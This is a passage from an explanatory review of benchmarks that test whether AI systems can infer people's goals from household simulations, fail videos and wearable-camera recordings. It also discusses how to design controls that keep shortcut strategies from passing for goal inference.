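| True belief | James sees apples in the fridge, leaves them and walks to a cabinet that contains wine | Wine or apple | Wine |
| False belief | Mark walks to a cabinet that contains a water glass, but the question states that he thinks there isn't one in it | Water glass or cupcake | Cupcake |
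| Updated belief | Mary opens a cabinet that contains chips and closes it | Chips or condiment bottle | Condiment bottle |
| Future actions | William closes one cabinet and walks towards another, in the direction of a dishwasher that contains a dish bowl | Wine glass or dish bowl | Dish bowl |

Jin and colleagues designed the fourth kind so that the observer also has to consider where the person might search later. But William found a wine glass in the first cabinet he opened and left it there, so an observer can find the answer without thinking about his route. The rule that people don't want what they have seen and left behind is enough to answer the questions about James, Mary and William. In Mark's case, the question states the relevant belief.

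### Detours caused by missing knowledge

The behaviour in these videos is imperfect mainly because the person doesn't know where things are. Jin and colleagues generated it with a planning program. The simulated person can see everything in a room except what is inside closed containers, and keeps track of how likely an object is to be in each place. Mary would have gone straight to the microwave if she had known the bottle was there, but opening six other containers was sensible given what she knew.

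The person rarely makes planning mistakes or fails permanently. Opening the wrong cabinet only delays the search slightly. The clip usually ends before the person finds the object, so the observer sees an unfinished attempt rather than a failure like that of the agent that wastes its key.

The right answer also may not be what the person really wanted. Mary, for example, might have been looking for a salmon. Jin and colleagues used an "ideal observer", a program that is given how the simulated person plans and what they have seen, and that rules out goals that don't fit the person's actions. Each question then pairs a goal that is still possible with one the program has ruled out. A high score therefore means that a system's answers match those of a program with a correct model of the person, which an assistant in a real home would not have.

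### The early scores

By 2025, the published scores on the goal questions were 74.0% for people, 34.0% for GPT-4 and 61.7% for BIP-ALM, Jin and colleagues' hybrid system. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* reports 67.5% for LLM-augmented inverse planning, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each action is under each goal.

The human figure is for people who only read the text. People who also watched the video scored 88.5%, so the best systems of the time were further behind people than the usual comparison suggests. The table shows the scores for each kind of goal question. GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

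| Observer | All goals | True belief | False belief | Updated belief | Future actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text only** | | | | | |
| People | 74.0% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4 | 34.0% | 48.0% | 42.7% | 2.7% | 42.7% |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J | 61.7% | 77.3% | 68.0% | 30.7% | 70.7% |
| **Video and text** | | | | | |
| People | 88.5% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4V | 34.7% | 56.0% | 26.7% | 4.0% | 52.0% |
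| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 73.3% | 62.7% | 77.3% | 72.0% | 80.0% |

The human scores come from 180 people and a random fifth of the questions, with five people answering each question in each format. On the updated-belief questions, people did much worse when they had only the text, even though the text of an item like Mary's contains everything they need. They may simply have lost track of what was in the first cabinet, because they had to find it in a long inventory.

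### Two right answers out of 75

GPT-4 got only two of the 75 updated-belief questions right (2.7%). Each question had two options, so random guessing would get about 37 right and would almost never get two or fewer. GPT-4 must therefore have been following a rule that reliably led to the wrong answer.

Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 assumed the person wanted something inside the container they had opened. To make this mistake so consistently, GPT-4 had to find the right container in the inventory and notice which of the two objects was in it, so it understood the text well enough but drew the wrong conclusion. Opening the first cabinet is some evidence that Mary wants chips, but closing it without taking them is much stronger evidence that she doesn't. GPT-4 apparently gave no weight to her closing the cabinet empty-handed.

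GPT-4V's results support this explanation. It scored 4% with video and text but 48% with video alone. With video alone, it had no inventory of the container's contents, so it could not apply the rule and had to guess.

Common ways of improving a model's answers did not help. GPT-4 still scored 2.7% when Jin and colleagues told it to reason step by step. Giving it two worked examples raised its score on the false-belief questions from 43% to 100%, but it then got none of the updated-belief questions right. SymbolicToM, a method that gives GPT-4 only the sentences about relevant objects, also scored zero. Removing the irrelevant text may have made the object in the container stand out more.

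Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer, small model that anyone can download, makes the same error. In a 2026 comparison, it got 1.3% of the updated-belief questions right. Its average of 44.7% over all four kinds of question is close to chance but doesn't reflect guessing, because it must have averaged about 59% on the other three. An average near 50% on the goal questions is therefore hard to interpret without the scores for each kind.

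### How BIP-ALM works

BIP-ALM stands for "Bayesian inverse planning accelerated by language models". Like LLM-augmented inverse planning, it uses a language model, though a small one, to estimate the probability of each action, then applies Bayes' rule to infer the goal from those estimates.

1. The system turns the video and text into a list of facts, such as that an apple is in the fridge, and a list of actions. GPT-4 parses the text. If the two sources conflict, the system believes the text.
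2. It creates one hypothesis for each possible answer, consisting of a goal and what the person believes.
3. At every step, it updates the list of places where the person might think the object is. When the person opens an empty cabinet, that cabinet comes off the list.
4. It gives the language model the goal, the state of the flat and the list of places, and reads off the probability the model assigns to the action the person actually took.
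5. It multiplies these probabilities over all the steps and chooses the hypothesis with the higher result.

In one example, Karen opens an oven that contains a plate and a cupcake, then closes it. The question is whether she wants a plate or a salmon. Opening the oven makes the plate more likely, but closing it reverses this. Over both actions, BIP-ALM calculates that the salmon is 1.32 times as likely as the plate, or a 57% probability if the two were equally likely beforehand. The answer is right, but the system should have been much more confident, because someone who wants a plate is unlikely to close an oven that contains one.

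The Bayesian calculation can only be as accurate as the language model's expectations about people. Jin and colleagues trained the small models on 20,000 examples of simulated behaviour, without showing them any questions. Before this training, BIP-ALM with GPT-J answered only 16% of the updated-belief questions correctly, even with video and text. The action probabilities can therefore also include the mistaken assumption that people might well leave behind what they want, and Bayes' rule doesn't correct it.

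BIP-ALM also did fairly well on real people's behaviour. Jin and colleagues had three people control the simulated person in two new flats and created 120 questions from the recordings, 60 of them about goals. Given video and text, BIP-ALM got 75% of these goal questions right using GPT-J and 68% using LLaMA 2. GPT-4 got 37% right from the text. But these people were also looking for assigned objects, and the system received correct outlines of all objects and the person's posture instead of recognising them in the video.

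### How AutoToM works

BIP-ALM always uses the same mental states, which its designers chose for object searches. AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, selects them for each question. A language model first extracts the events and proposes the smallest set of mental states that might be enough to answer the question. It then suggests a few possible values for each one, such as "Mark thinks the salmon is in the microwave", and discards the unlikely ones. Next, it estimates how likely each action is given a goal and belief, and how likely each belief is given what the person saw. Ordinary code combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

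AutoToM starts with only the last action. If the result is too uncertain, it adds another mental state, and if that isn't enough, it goes back one action and repeats the procedure. In one of the belief questions, Mark is looking for a salmon. He has opened the stove and four cabinets and is about to open the microwave. This takes 23 steps, but AutoToM needs only the last one to give a 99.8% probability that he thinks there is a salmon in the microwave.

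AutoToM's stopping rule is quite lenient. Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 0.693 when two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. AutoToM adds 0.02 for each mental state in the model and stops when the total is 0.693 or less. With three mental states, as in Mark's case, it stops as soon as one of two answers reaches about 67%. If the last action slightly favours the wrong goal, AutoToM may stop before using an earlier action that would have ruled that goal out.

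On MMToM-QA, considering earlier actions seems to make surprisingly little difference, at least for AutoToM. Its first version scored 75.5% over all questions, including those about beliefs. It scored 74.3% when it could use only the last action and 76.5% when it had to use all of them, which took four times as many tokens. Choosing the mental states automatically didn't help here either, since a version that always used the same full set scored 79.8%.

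AutoToM did worse on the goal questions than on the belief questions. The first version got 62.3% of the goal questions right, and a later one got 69.3%.

### A verified record of events

Newer systems do much better, and the reason is informative about the test. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, asked whether language models fail because they can't reason about minds or because they lose track of what has happened. Their system, PDDL-Mind, hands the second job to a program. It uses three calls to a language model:

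- The model translates the starting situation into PDDL, the formal planning notation.
- It translates the story into a sequence of actions, choosing from a fixed set such as moving, opening and closing. A program then carries them out one by one, ignoring any that are impossible, and records the result.
- The model receives this record together with the question and answers it.

With GPT-4o, PDDL-Mind scored 88.3% on all of MMToM-QA. It scored 77.4% when the model received the translated actions but no verified record, and 74.9% when the model also had to write the rules itself. The table compares PDDL-Mind with a plain prompt for step-by-step reasoning.

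| Language model | Beliefs, prompt only | Beliefs, PDDL-Mind | Goals, prompt only | Goals, PDDL-Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 91.0% | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 51.5% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 70.6% | 80.3% | 42.0% | 68.7% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because, judging by the percentages, the plain-prompt scores come from a sample of 350 questions and the PDDL-Mind scores from all 600. But this difference can't explain a gain of around 40 points on the goal questions. Over all questions, PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o also scored higher than people who read only the text (82.5%), though not higher than people who also watched the video (93.0%).

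Yi and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of such benchmarks lies mostly in following events, and much less in reasoning about beliefs. This is only partly right, because after every action the record lists everything the person has seen so far, as well as the state of the flat. Working out what someone has seen is a central part of theory of mind, and here the program does it for the model. It would be fairer to separate the two by giving the model a correct record of where everything is, but leaving it to work out what the person has seen.

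The list makes many goal questions easy because a model can rule out any option that the person has seen and left, without considering how people plan or what mistakes they make. This rule would not help in the maze, where the agent that wastes its key never reaches a gem and so never leaves one behind.

The models still make reasoning errors. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's remaining mistakes, half on MMToM-QA and half on a related test. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, the model had classified a cabinet as a room, so the program rejected the person's attempts to open it. In the other 27, the record was correct but the model misinterpreted it.

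One of those 27 repeats GPT-4's earlier mistake. Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips inside and closes the door. The options for what she is looking for are chips and a remote control. GPT-4o wrote that leaving the chips suggested she was looking for something else, but it still chose the chips because nothing she had done pointed to a remote control. With only two options, ruling out the chips was enough to identify the right answer.

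### Deciding what counts as evidence

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) reported still higher scores with a system called PIP-ToM. The system keeps a separate record for each person, containing only what that person saw, heard or did. It also classifies each possible answer by the kind of mental state the answer describes, and uses this to decide which evidence matters.

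The system then adjusts the probabilities from an underlying inverse-planning model. It multiplies the relevant probability by a factor above one if a piece of evidence supports an answer, capping the result at one, and by a factor below one if the evidence contradicts it. Neutral evidence leaves the probability unchanged. For example, an empty cabinet is evidence that the object isn't there, but a cabinet the person never opened is not.

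| Language model | Goals, model alone | Goals, PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 90.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 27.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.7% | 78.0% |

With either of the two GPT models, PIP-ToM scored slightly higher on the goal questions than people who had both the video and the text. GPT-5.4 alone got 98.0% of the belief questions right but only 49.7% of the goal questions, no better than a coin toss.

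Liao and colleagues also tested PIP-ToM with parts removed. With GPT-4o, its goal score fell to 76.0% when it used the full record of events instead of each person's own store, and to 70.5% when it no longer matched evidence to the kind of answer. Both parts therefore help it infer goals, and knowing what the person saw is not enough by itself.

However, the researchers chose the factors themselves, and the system interprets questions partly through rules written for each type of task. Some of the knowledge about what counts as evidence for a goal therefore comes from people who knew the benchmark. The results show that GPT-5.4 can answer these questions with the right support, but not that it would find the same approach by itself in an unfamiliar situation. The strength of the factors matters less. When Liao and colleagues reduced the exponent that controls their strength by a quarter,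 GPT-5.4's goal score fell from 91.3% to 87.3%.

### Failed help or deliberate deception

MMToM-QA has only one person in each flat. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) extends the test to people who talk to each other or act on the same objects. It also splits the information between video and text, so an observer has to combine them. When nobody speaks, for instance, the text may describe the first half of an event and the video may show the second. The benchmark has 900 questions, divided equally among questions about what a person believes, what they want to do for or to someone else, and what they think the other person wants.

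These questions come closer to the problem of failed behaviour. Liao and colleagues give the example of Jessica, who tells Kevin to look for a magazine in the bedroom cabinet, where he finds nothing. Jessica may have thought the magazine was there and failed to help him, or she may have known it was on the table and deliberately misled him. The outcome is the same in both cases, so an observer can infer her goal only from what she believed.

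People answered 94.4% of the questions about such social goals correctly. GPT-4o scored 57.0% alone and 92.0% with PDDL-Mind, while GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% alone and 89.0% with PIP-ToM. Newer models have therefore closed much of the gap with people without these added methods, but they have not done so on the goal questions in MMToM-QA.

For these questions, how a system interprets evidence matters more than whose evidence it is. For example, knowing that Kevin heard Jessica's advice doesn't reveal why she gave it. With GPT-4o, PIP-ToM's score stayed at about 84% when Liao and colleagues removed the separate stores, but fell to 67.7% when they removed the step that matches evidence to answers.

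Two other household tests require different inferences. In *MARPLE* (2024), which is modelled on detective stories, the observer watches a replay of events in a simulated home and must identify as early as possible who caused a change. People did better than GPT-4. In the *Preference-based Planning* benchmark (2025), an assistant sees a few demonstrations of how someone likes things done and must then plan a new task to suit them, so it has to infer a lasting preference rather than only which object the person wants at the moment.

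### Scoring the help instead of the answer

An assistant can also show what it has inferred by helping. In *Watch-And-Help* (Puig et al., 2020), it watches a simulated person complete a household task, then tries to help that person achieve the same goal faster in a different flat. The score depends on whether the two succeed and how much time the assistant saves. MMToM-QA uses the same simulator and planner.

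This kind of score better reflects an assistant's purpose, and it can reward partial knowledge. An assistant that can't tell whether someone is setting the table for two or for four can still usefully bring two plates, whereas a multiple-choice question would make it guess. Mistakes also have realistic consequences, because an assistant that fetches the wrong things may get in the way or move something the person needs.

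The score, however, mixes several abilities. An assistant may infer the goal correctly but save no time because it plans badly or keeps getting in the person's way. Another may fail to infer the goal and still save time by opening cabinets that the person would have had to search. A designer can separate these effects by also running the assistant with the true goal and with a random one. The difference between its normal and true-goal scores shows how much its errors about the goal lower the score.

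In *Watch-And-Help*, the first demonstration shows the task being completed, so the assistant can learn the goal from the outcome. A test in which the demonstration stopped early or failed would be harder and more relevant here.

*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2022) tests whether a robot can interpret an ambiguous request. The robot first watches someone work towards a goal and then receives an instruction that could refer to several objects, such as a request for "that one". The person's actions contain no mistakes, but their instruction is incomplete. To bring the right object, the robot has to combine the words with the goal it infers from the person's actions.

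### Modelling people as running routines

All the inverse-planning systems above explain behaviour by goals and beliefs. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) is instead based on the idea that much everyday behaviour follows routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing, which people carry out without making a new plan each time. Its method, ROTE, has a language model write short programs that could have produced the observed actions. It then uses Bayesian inference to decide which programs are most probable and predicts what the person will do next.

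Mary's search could come from a program that opens kitchen containers one by one until it finds the right object. The program predicts that she will probably try another container, without calculating how a rational person would search. In gridworlds and a household simulator, ROTE predicted behaviour from a few observations better than the alternatives its developers tested, including language models that predicted the next action directly.

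Routines could explain some mistakes that inverse planning handles badly. Someone who has rearranged their kitchen may keep opening the cabinet where the glasses used to be, even though they know the glasses have moved. An inverse planning model built on the assumption that people act on what they know would treat this as evidence that they want something else from that cabinet. A program that represents the old habit would predict the action correctly.

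But an observer can predict the action without inferring the goal. The program "go to the left-hand cabinet and open it" fits this behaviour perfectly, yet it contains no reference to glasses. To be useful to an assistant, the program has to include what ends the routine, for example that the person stops searching once they have a glass. When the search fails, that condition is never met, and the observer has to infer it from the same incomplete evidence as before.

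## Video of real people, including failed attempts

The simulated people in household tests choose from a fixed set of actions, so they may open the wrong cabinet but don't fumble with its handle. Real people fumble, misjudge distances and slip on ice, so recordings of them contain failures that no designer thought of. The observer also has to pick out the important movements from the picture.

The goals are also harder to list in advance. *Learning Goals from Failure* (Epstein and Vondrick, 2020) gives the example of a person heating a wine bottle with a blowtorch. Viewers understand that the person wants to open the bottle, but few would have listed this beforehand as a use for a blowtorch. An observer often has to describe the goal in its own words, and someone has to judge whether the description is right. For a video found online, nobody may know for certain what the person wanted.

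### Clips from fail compilations

Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, collected 20,338 clips, totalling over 50 hours, from YouTube compilations of "fails". They cut the compilations into separate scenes and kept those lasting 3 to 30 seconds. The failures have many causes, including poor planning, lack of skill, things the person couldn't see and interference from others, such as a bird swooping in.

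The main label in this dataset is the moment of failure, not the goal. Three online workers marked the point in each labelled video where the action stops being intentional, and their answers typically varied by about half a second. A fourth worker's mark fell within one second of an earlier one in 88% of test videos, compared with 76% for the best neural network. But always guessing a point near the middle of the clip was right 53% of the time, because the clips are short.

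Epstein and Vondrick then labelled the goals in part of the collection. For 4,675 training videos and 3,404 test videos, they asked workers "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?" They reduced each answer to a subject, a verb and an object, as in "athlete wins game" or "man spills groceries".

Their network first learned to find the moment of failure and to tell whether the parts of a video were in a consistent order, neither of which requires goal labels. They then froze the network and trained a simple decoder to predict the three words from its internal representation of the video. On average, the decoder got 36.3% of individual words right, but it got all three right only 3.3% of the time. With random features in place of the trained network, it got 30.4% of the words and 1.4% of the triples right, so most of the score on individual words did not depend on what the network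 had learned.

Epstein and Vondrick conclude that seeing failures is crucial for learning about goals. A network trained on a large collection of mostly successful actions did worse than theirs on both measures, at 30.0% and 2.1%. But it did slightly better when the right answer only had to be among the decoder's five best guesses, so the evidence for their conclusion is fairly weak.

The test also provides little evidence about inferring goals from failed behaviour, because the decoder had to name the goal only when shown footage from before the failure. For later footage, the right answer was what went wrong. A second experiment comes closer to testing this. The researchers adjusted the network's representation of the failed part until the network classified it as intentional, then ran the decoder again. This put the labelled goal among the decoder's five best guesses only 1.6 percentage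 points more often.

*Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) turned descriptions of these clips into fixed classes of goal-directed and unintentional actions, and dropped any class with fewer than 15 videos. This makes answers easier to score but removes unusual goals, which are a main reason for using such footage.

### Newer models on the same clips

No published study appears to have tested whether current vision-language models can tell what the people in these clips were trying to do. The closest tests cover why something went wrong or what happened.

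In *Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities*, Grover, Vineet and Rawat (2024) asked early video models to explain the failures. Telling the models the person's goal raised 13 of the 16 reported scores. On multiple-choice questions, for example, the best model's explanations matched the right one 67% of the time when it was told the goal and 46% when it wasn't. This suggests that the models often hadn't worked out the goal themselves, though the extra text may also have helped by describing the scene.

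The researchers then had the best model describe the video, identify the goal and explain the failure, in that order, proposing several answers at each step and choosing one. With this procedure, its free-form explanations scored 28%, up from 24% with a plain prompt. The researchers scored only the final explanation, so it is unclear how often the model chose the right goal.

*Black Swan* (2024) splits each of 1,655 clips from the Oops! test set into the parts before, during and after a surprising event. In one task, the observer sees only the first and last parts and has to work out what happened in between. In another, it sees the whole clip. The table shows how often the observer was right when choosing between three explanations and when judging whether a single explanation was true.

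| Observer | Event hidden: choose | Event hidden: judge | Whole clip: choose | Whole clip: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 62.4% | 79.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7% | 63.2% | 71.0% | 52.9% |
| People | 90.0% | 85.3% | 95.3% | 92.0% |

Both models scored far below people even when the models saw the whole video. Perception was part of the problem. LLaVA-Video, a model that anyone can download, scored 58.6% on a sample of the hidden-event questions, 65.0% when it also received people's descriptions of the beginning and end, and 68.6% when people also described what had changed between the two. That is still well below the human score, so the remaining errors probably include mistakes in reasoning, unless the descriptions left out important details.

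These scores are a poor guide to goal inference. In one case, GPT-4o assumed that a garbage truck had picked up the garbage, as such trucks normally do, when it had malfunctioned. That assumption was wrong about the event but would have led the model to the right goal. A model could also describe a fall perfectly without knowing what the person was trying to do.

The models are also old. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a more recent test of intuitive visual reasoning, covers 24 newer models. It attributes 94% of their 8,573 wrong answers to misreading what a scene shows, or to missing or misreading what it only implies. The rest include answers where the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion. A person's goal is usually something a scene only implies, so failing to infer it could count as missing a fact instead of as a reasoning error. The 94% figure therefore doesn't show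 that newer models would be good at inferring goals if they could see better. A model, Claude Opus 5, classified the errors based on the question and the two answers.

### A benchmark for wearable assistants

Test designers can avoid guessing people's goals by choosing them before filming. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used this approach. Its 363 participants acted out short scripts while wearing smart glasses that recorded what they saw and heard. They made 3,482 recordings, about 30 hours in total.

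The "goal" is a request that the wearer might make to a digital assistant. In one script, the participant puts something in a recycling bin and then has a different kind of item in front of them. The right answer is to search for whether that item can be recycled. Besides the video and sound, the observer may receive invented calendar entries, messages and other app data, and descriptions of the same person's earlier recordings.

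In the multiple-choice version, people chose the right request from four similar ones 93% of the time, compared with about 84% for the best model. When the options were very different, people scored 97% and the best model 91%. Models did much worse when they had to write the request themselves, and the best one wrote a relevant request about 57% of the time.

In the detailed results of Veerabadran and colleagues, which cover a slightly smaller version of the dataset, GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 55%. This score is an average that counts a very relevant request as 1, a borderline one as 0.5 and an irrelevant one as 0, so the share of clearly useful requests could be lower than 55%. A language model scored the requests with access to the reference answer and notes from the script, and it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. The models tested date from 2025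 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

The benchmark shows people having some difficulties, but these are staged. One script involves a leaf blower that doesn't work. In another, a participant tries to play a C chord on the piano and says that it doesn't sound right, and the correct option is a request to search for how to play it. People and models all got this item right, but none of the other three options involved a piano, so recognising the instrument was enough to choose correctly.

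Speech can make the answer even more obvious. One participant reads out a to-do list, reaches "file taxes" and says they aren't sure how to do it. From the video alone, a model suggested a playlist of relaxing music, but with a transcript it gave a relevant answer. A real assistant should listen to its user, but this example tests whether the model can pick out a stated need more than whether it can infer a goal from actions.

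The benchmark is least informative about unplanned failures. Three raters checked each recording, partly for how well it followed the script, and about 80% passed. This check could have removed recordings in which a participant made a genuine mistake and strayed from the script. Those recordings would have shown real errors by people whose assigned goal the researchers already knew.

### Intentions in open language

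In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) describe a system that recognises intentions without choosing from a fixed list. One video-language model proposes up to five possible goals, and a second chooses the one that best explains the video. They developed the system on IntentQA, a set of questions about what people in videos intend. In one video, a man points at a screen to guide a child's attention.

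When given five answer options, the system's second model scored 85.2% on the test questions, compared with 78.5% for people. This doesn't show that the model understands intentions better than people do, because it had trained on other questions from the same dataset. A GPT baseline also scored 51.6% without the video, when guessing would give 20%. Rahimi and colleagues note that answer options allow a model to exploit "structural shortcuts".

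The full two-stage system did much worse when it had to produce the options itself. The wording of its answers overlapped little with the reference answers, and on the test questions it scored slightly below an untrained model of the same family on all four similarity measures. It did better than models that Rahimi and colleagues had trained to answer directly, and similarity is a crude measure, because "make coffee" and "prepare a hot drink" could both describe the same goal well. But these results give little reason to think that proposing goals first has solved the open-language problem.

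The system is also not designed for failed behaviour. Rahimi and colleagues assume that the person is neither deceptive nor pursuing an unattainable goal, so that actions reliably reveal intentions. Someone pulling at a permanently locked door does not fit this assumption, even though the intention is obvious.

### Opinion or known truth

The goal labels for the Oops! clips are workers' opinions, though often based on good evidence. A person running towards the edge of a raft, for example, probably means to jump. But close agreement on when something went wrong does not mean that people agree on what the person wanted. Someone who falls over on purpose for the camera may look just like someone who slips, and a worker's label cannot be used to tell them apart.

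Some clips don't have a single right answer. Epstein and colleagues include a clip of two children playing a game that only one can win. The question "What was the goal in this video?" doesn't specify which child it is about, and one child's failure is the other's success. Playback speed can also affect the label, because people judge intentions partly by how fast someone moves. Sitting down slowly looks deliberate, while dropping suddenly into a seat looks like an accident.

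A model that matches such labels has matched viewers' opinions, which may differ from the person's real goal. Assigning the goal beforehand removes this uncertainty, but the footage may still not reveal the goal. In one of the wearable recordings, a participant drew a vase whose details were hard to make out. The reference answer was a search for pictures of vases and flowers. All three human raters chose drawing tutorials instead, a sensible answer that counted as wrong.

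Datasets of mistakes in practical tasks may offer a compromise. *EgoOops* (2024) contains first-person videos of people following written instructions, and the model's task is to label each step as correct, a mistake or a correction. Earlier datasets cover errors in cooking and assembly. In EgoOops, the model is given the instructions, so it only has to find the error and doesn't have to infer the goal. A designer could hide the instructions, stop the video soon after a mistake and ask what the person was trying to make. The instructions would provide the right answer, and the labelled corrections would show whether the person noticed the mistake.

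New recordings could include more serious failures if the designer gave people difficult goals and kept every attempt. Ideally, at least one version of the test would have no sound, since people who are struggling often say what they are trying to do.

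## Checking whether a high score reflects goal inference

Several of the tests described so far include items, like the piano question, that an observer can answer without considering what the person did. A high score therefore doesn't show how the observer got it. To find out, a designer has to list the simple strategies that could be mistaken for goal inference and include items on which those strategies fail.

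### Cheap strategies

Without any idea of what the agent is planning, an observer can name:

- the outcome, such as the gem the agent ends up with
- the object nearest to the agent when the recording stops
- the last object the agent touched, or whatever is inside it
- the most common goal, such as gold rather than silver
- the first option on the list

When an agent walks straight to a gem and takes it, a system can correctly identify the gem as the goal just by naming the outcome, the nearest object or the last object touched. A test made up of such recordings can't distinguish these rules from goal inference. A system can also beat chance without using the recording, by naming the most common goal if some goals appear more often than others, or by choosing the first option if the right answer tends to be listed first.

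The outcome rule doesn't work on failed demonstrations, because the agent ends up with something other than its goal, or with nothing. This matters in practice because two of the methods tested in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* became more confident that the agent preferred the restaurant where it finally ate.

But if every recording shows a failure, an observer can reverse the rule and name whatever the agent approached but did not get. Suppose there are three gems and the agent always ends up with the wrong one. Rejecting that gem raises the chance of a correct guess from 33% to 50%, and the last door the agent tried may show which of the other two it wanted. A similar shortcut could work in MMToM-QA, the household test, where an observer that reversed GPT-4's answers to the 75 updated-belief questions would have got 73 right.

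Adding ordinary successes helps, but an observer could still assume the outcome is the goal when the agent looks competent and rule it out when the agent looks confused. Including accidental successes prevents this shortcut from working. For example, an agent wants to spell "pear" and has already stacked "ear". It has planned badly and means to put the "p" on the table, but it slips and drops the block on top of the tower. Its behaviour looks confused, but the outcome is its goal. The test should also include the opposite case described earlier, in which a slip completes a word the agent never wanted.

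Abandoned goals are another way to stop the reversed rule, which always names the gem the agent failed to get, from scoring well. When an agent gives up on the red gem and sets off for the yellow one, the designer can ask which gem it wanted at first and which it wants now. The reversed rule gives the wrong answer to the second question. The restaurant task has a similar contrast between turning back from a closed restaurant and turning back from an open one. With a suitable mix of recordings, none of these rules does better than chance.

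### Controls, starting with the cheapest

A designer can first ask the same questions with the actions hidden. If the score stays well above chance, the model can get part of the answer from the layout, the wording or general knowledge. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give an example about beliefs. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and someone moves it to the bedroom while she is out. A model may correctly predict that she will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually found there. A model can reasonably use such knowledge as a prior, but only the improvement in its score when it sees the actions is evidence that it can interpret behaviour.

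Next, the designer can shuffle the options. Gusmão and colleagues found that all four language models they tested tended to neglect goals in the middle of the list, and that GPT-4o preferred the first one. To measure such biases, it is better to ask each question several times with the true goal in different positions, because using one random order per question turns the bias into random errors. If the observer picks a different goal when the order changes, it is not choosing based on the evidence.

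Renaming the objects shows how much the observer relies on what it knows about them. Gusmão and colleagues point out that language models become much worse at planning when familiar names are disguised, and they suggest the same check for goal recognition. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) makes broader changes in a task where the observer has to consider what another person can see. Its 12 scenes vary the colours of the blocks, which letter goes with which colour, which letter marks the target, and whether the instruction asks for the smallest or the largest block. The researchers note that in another of their tasks, which uses animated triangles, a model could still recognise a typical pattern of movement without attributing any mental state, so they plan to play the animations backwards.

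A lower score after renaming doesn't prove that the observer had relied on familiar names, because it may have lost track of which letter stands for what. Losing track can lower scores substantially. Yi and colleagues found that a verified record of events roughly doubled GPT-4o's score on household goals. The designer should therefore include control questions about where things are. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, generated new stories with such questions. Most models tracked the world better than they tracked mental states, and goal-directed reasoning was the hardest task.

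The designer can also add evidence gradually. If accuracy hardly changes, as with GPT-4o in the planning problems, this suggests that the observer makes little use of the actions. Rising accuracy is only weak evidence of inference, because the nearest-object rule also improves as the agent approaches its goal. A more informative test is whether the answer changes at the right moment. In the restaurant task, the researchers predicted which action would be the most informative, then measured how far the probabilities moved at each step, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the inverse-planning method's probabilities moved by 0.47 at the predicted action and by 0.30 at the next most influential one.

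Matched pairs take more work, but they test most directly whether the observer understands why an action matters. Designers should also write each shortcut as a short program, run it on the whole test, and use the best shortcut's score, rather than chance, as the baseline to beat.

These programs also help interpret a model's score. Suppose the nearest-object rule gets 80 of 100 items right and a model gets 85. If the model got all of those 80 right but only five of the other 20, it probably followed the rule. If it got 68 of the 80 and 17 of the 20, it did equally well whether or not the rule worked, so the rule doesn't explain its score.

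### A matched pair with one key

The maze that Alanqary and colleagues used has everything needed for a matched pair. The following pair adapts the earlier made-up example of the wasted key, replacing the yellow gem with a blue one. The recording stops as soon as the agent unlocks the first of the red gem's two doors.

In version A, the blue gem lies in the open, right beside the door. In version B, it lies just behind the door. Everything else, including the actions, is the same.

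An agent that wanted the blue gem in version A would have picked it up without using the key, so it probably wants the red gem and has planned badly. In version B, the agent should unlock the door if it wants the blue gem. It could still want the red gem, but then unlocking the door would be a mistake.

Suppose each gem is equally likely to be the agent's goal before it acts. As in the earlier example, an agent that wants the red gem opens the door with probability 0.30 if it is a bounded planner and 0.001 if it is Boltzmann-rational. If the agent wants the blue gem, the probabilities in version A are 0.01 for a bounded planner and 0.05 for a Boltzmann-rational agent. In version B, the probability is 0.90 for both.

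| Observer | Version A: blue gem in the open | Version B: blue gem behind the door | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal the designer assigned | Red | Blue | – |
| Names the outcome | No gem yet | No gem yet | 0 |
| Names the nearest gem | Blue | Blue | 1 |
| Names the first option | Same gem as in B | Same gem as in A | 1 |
| Names the gem the agent can no longer reach | Red | Red | 1 |
| Assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent | Blue, 98% | Blue, 99.9% | 1 |
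| Assumes a bounded planner | Red, 97% | Blue, 75% | 2 |

The pair therefore detects observers that use any of several simple rules, and those that reason carefully but don't expect planning mistakes. The designer should score the two versions together, because an observer that gives the same answer to both gets half of the items right but none of the pairs.

A good test needs several pairs that change different facts, because an observer can pass any single pair by following some rule that doesn't require inferring the goal. It could pass this pair, for example, by naming the first gem beyond the door that the agent has just opened. To catch this, the designer can extend version B so that the agent walks past the blue gem to the second door, which makes red the right answer again.

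### An audit of eight datasets

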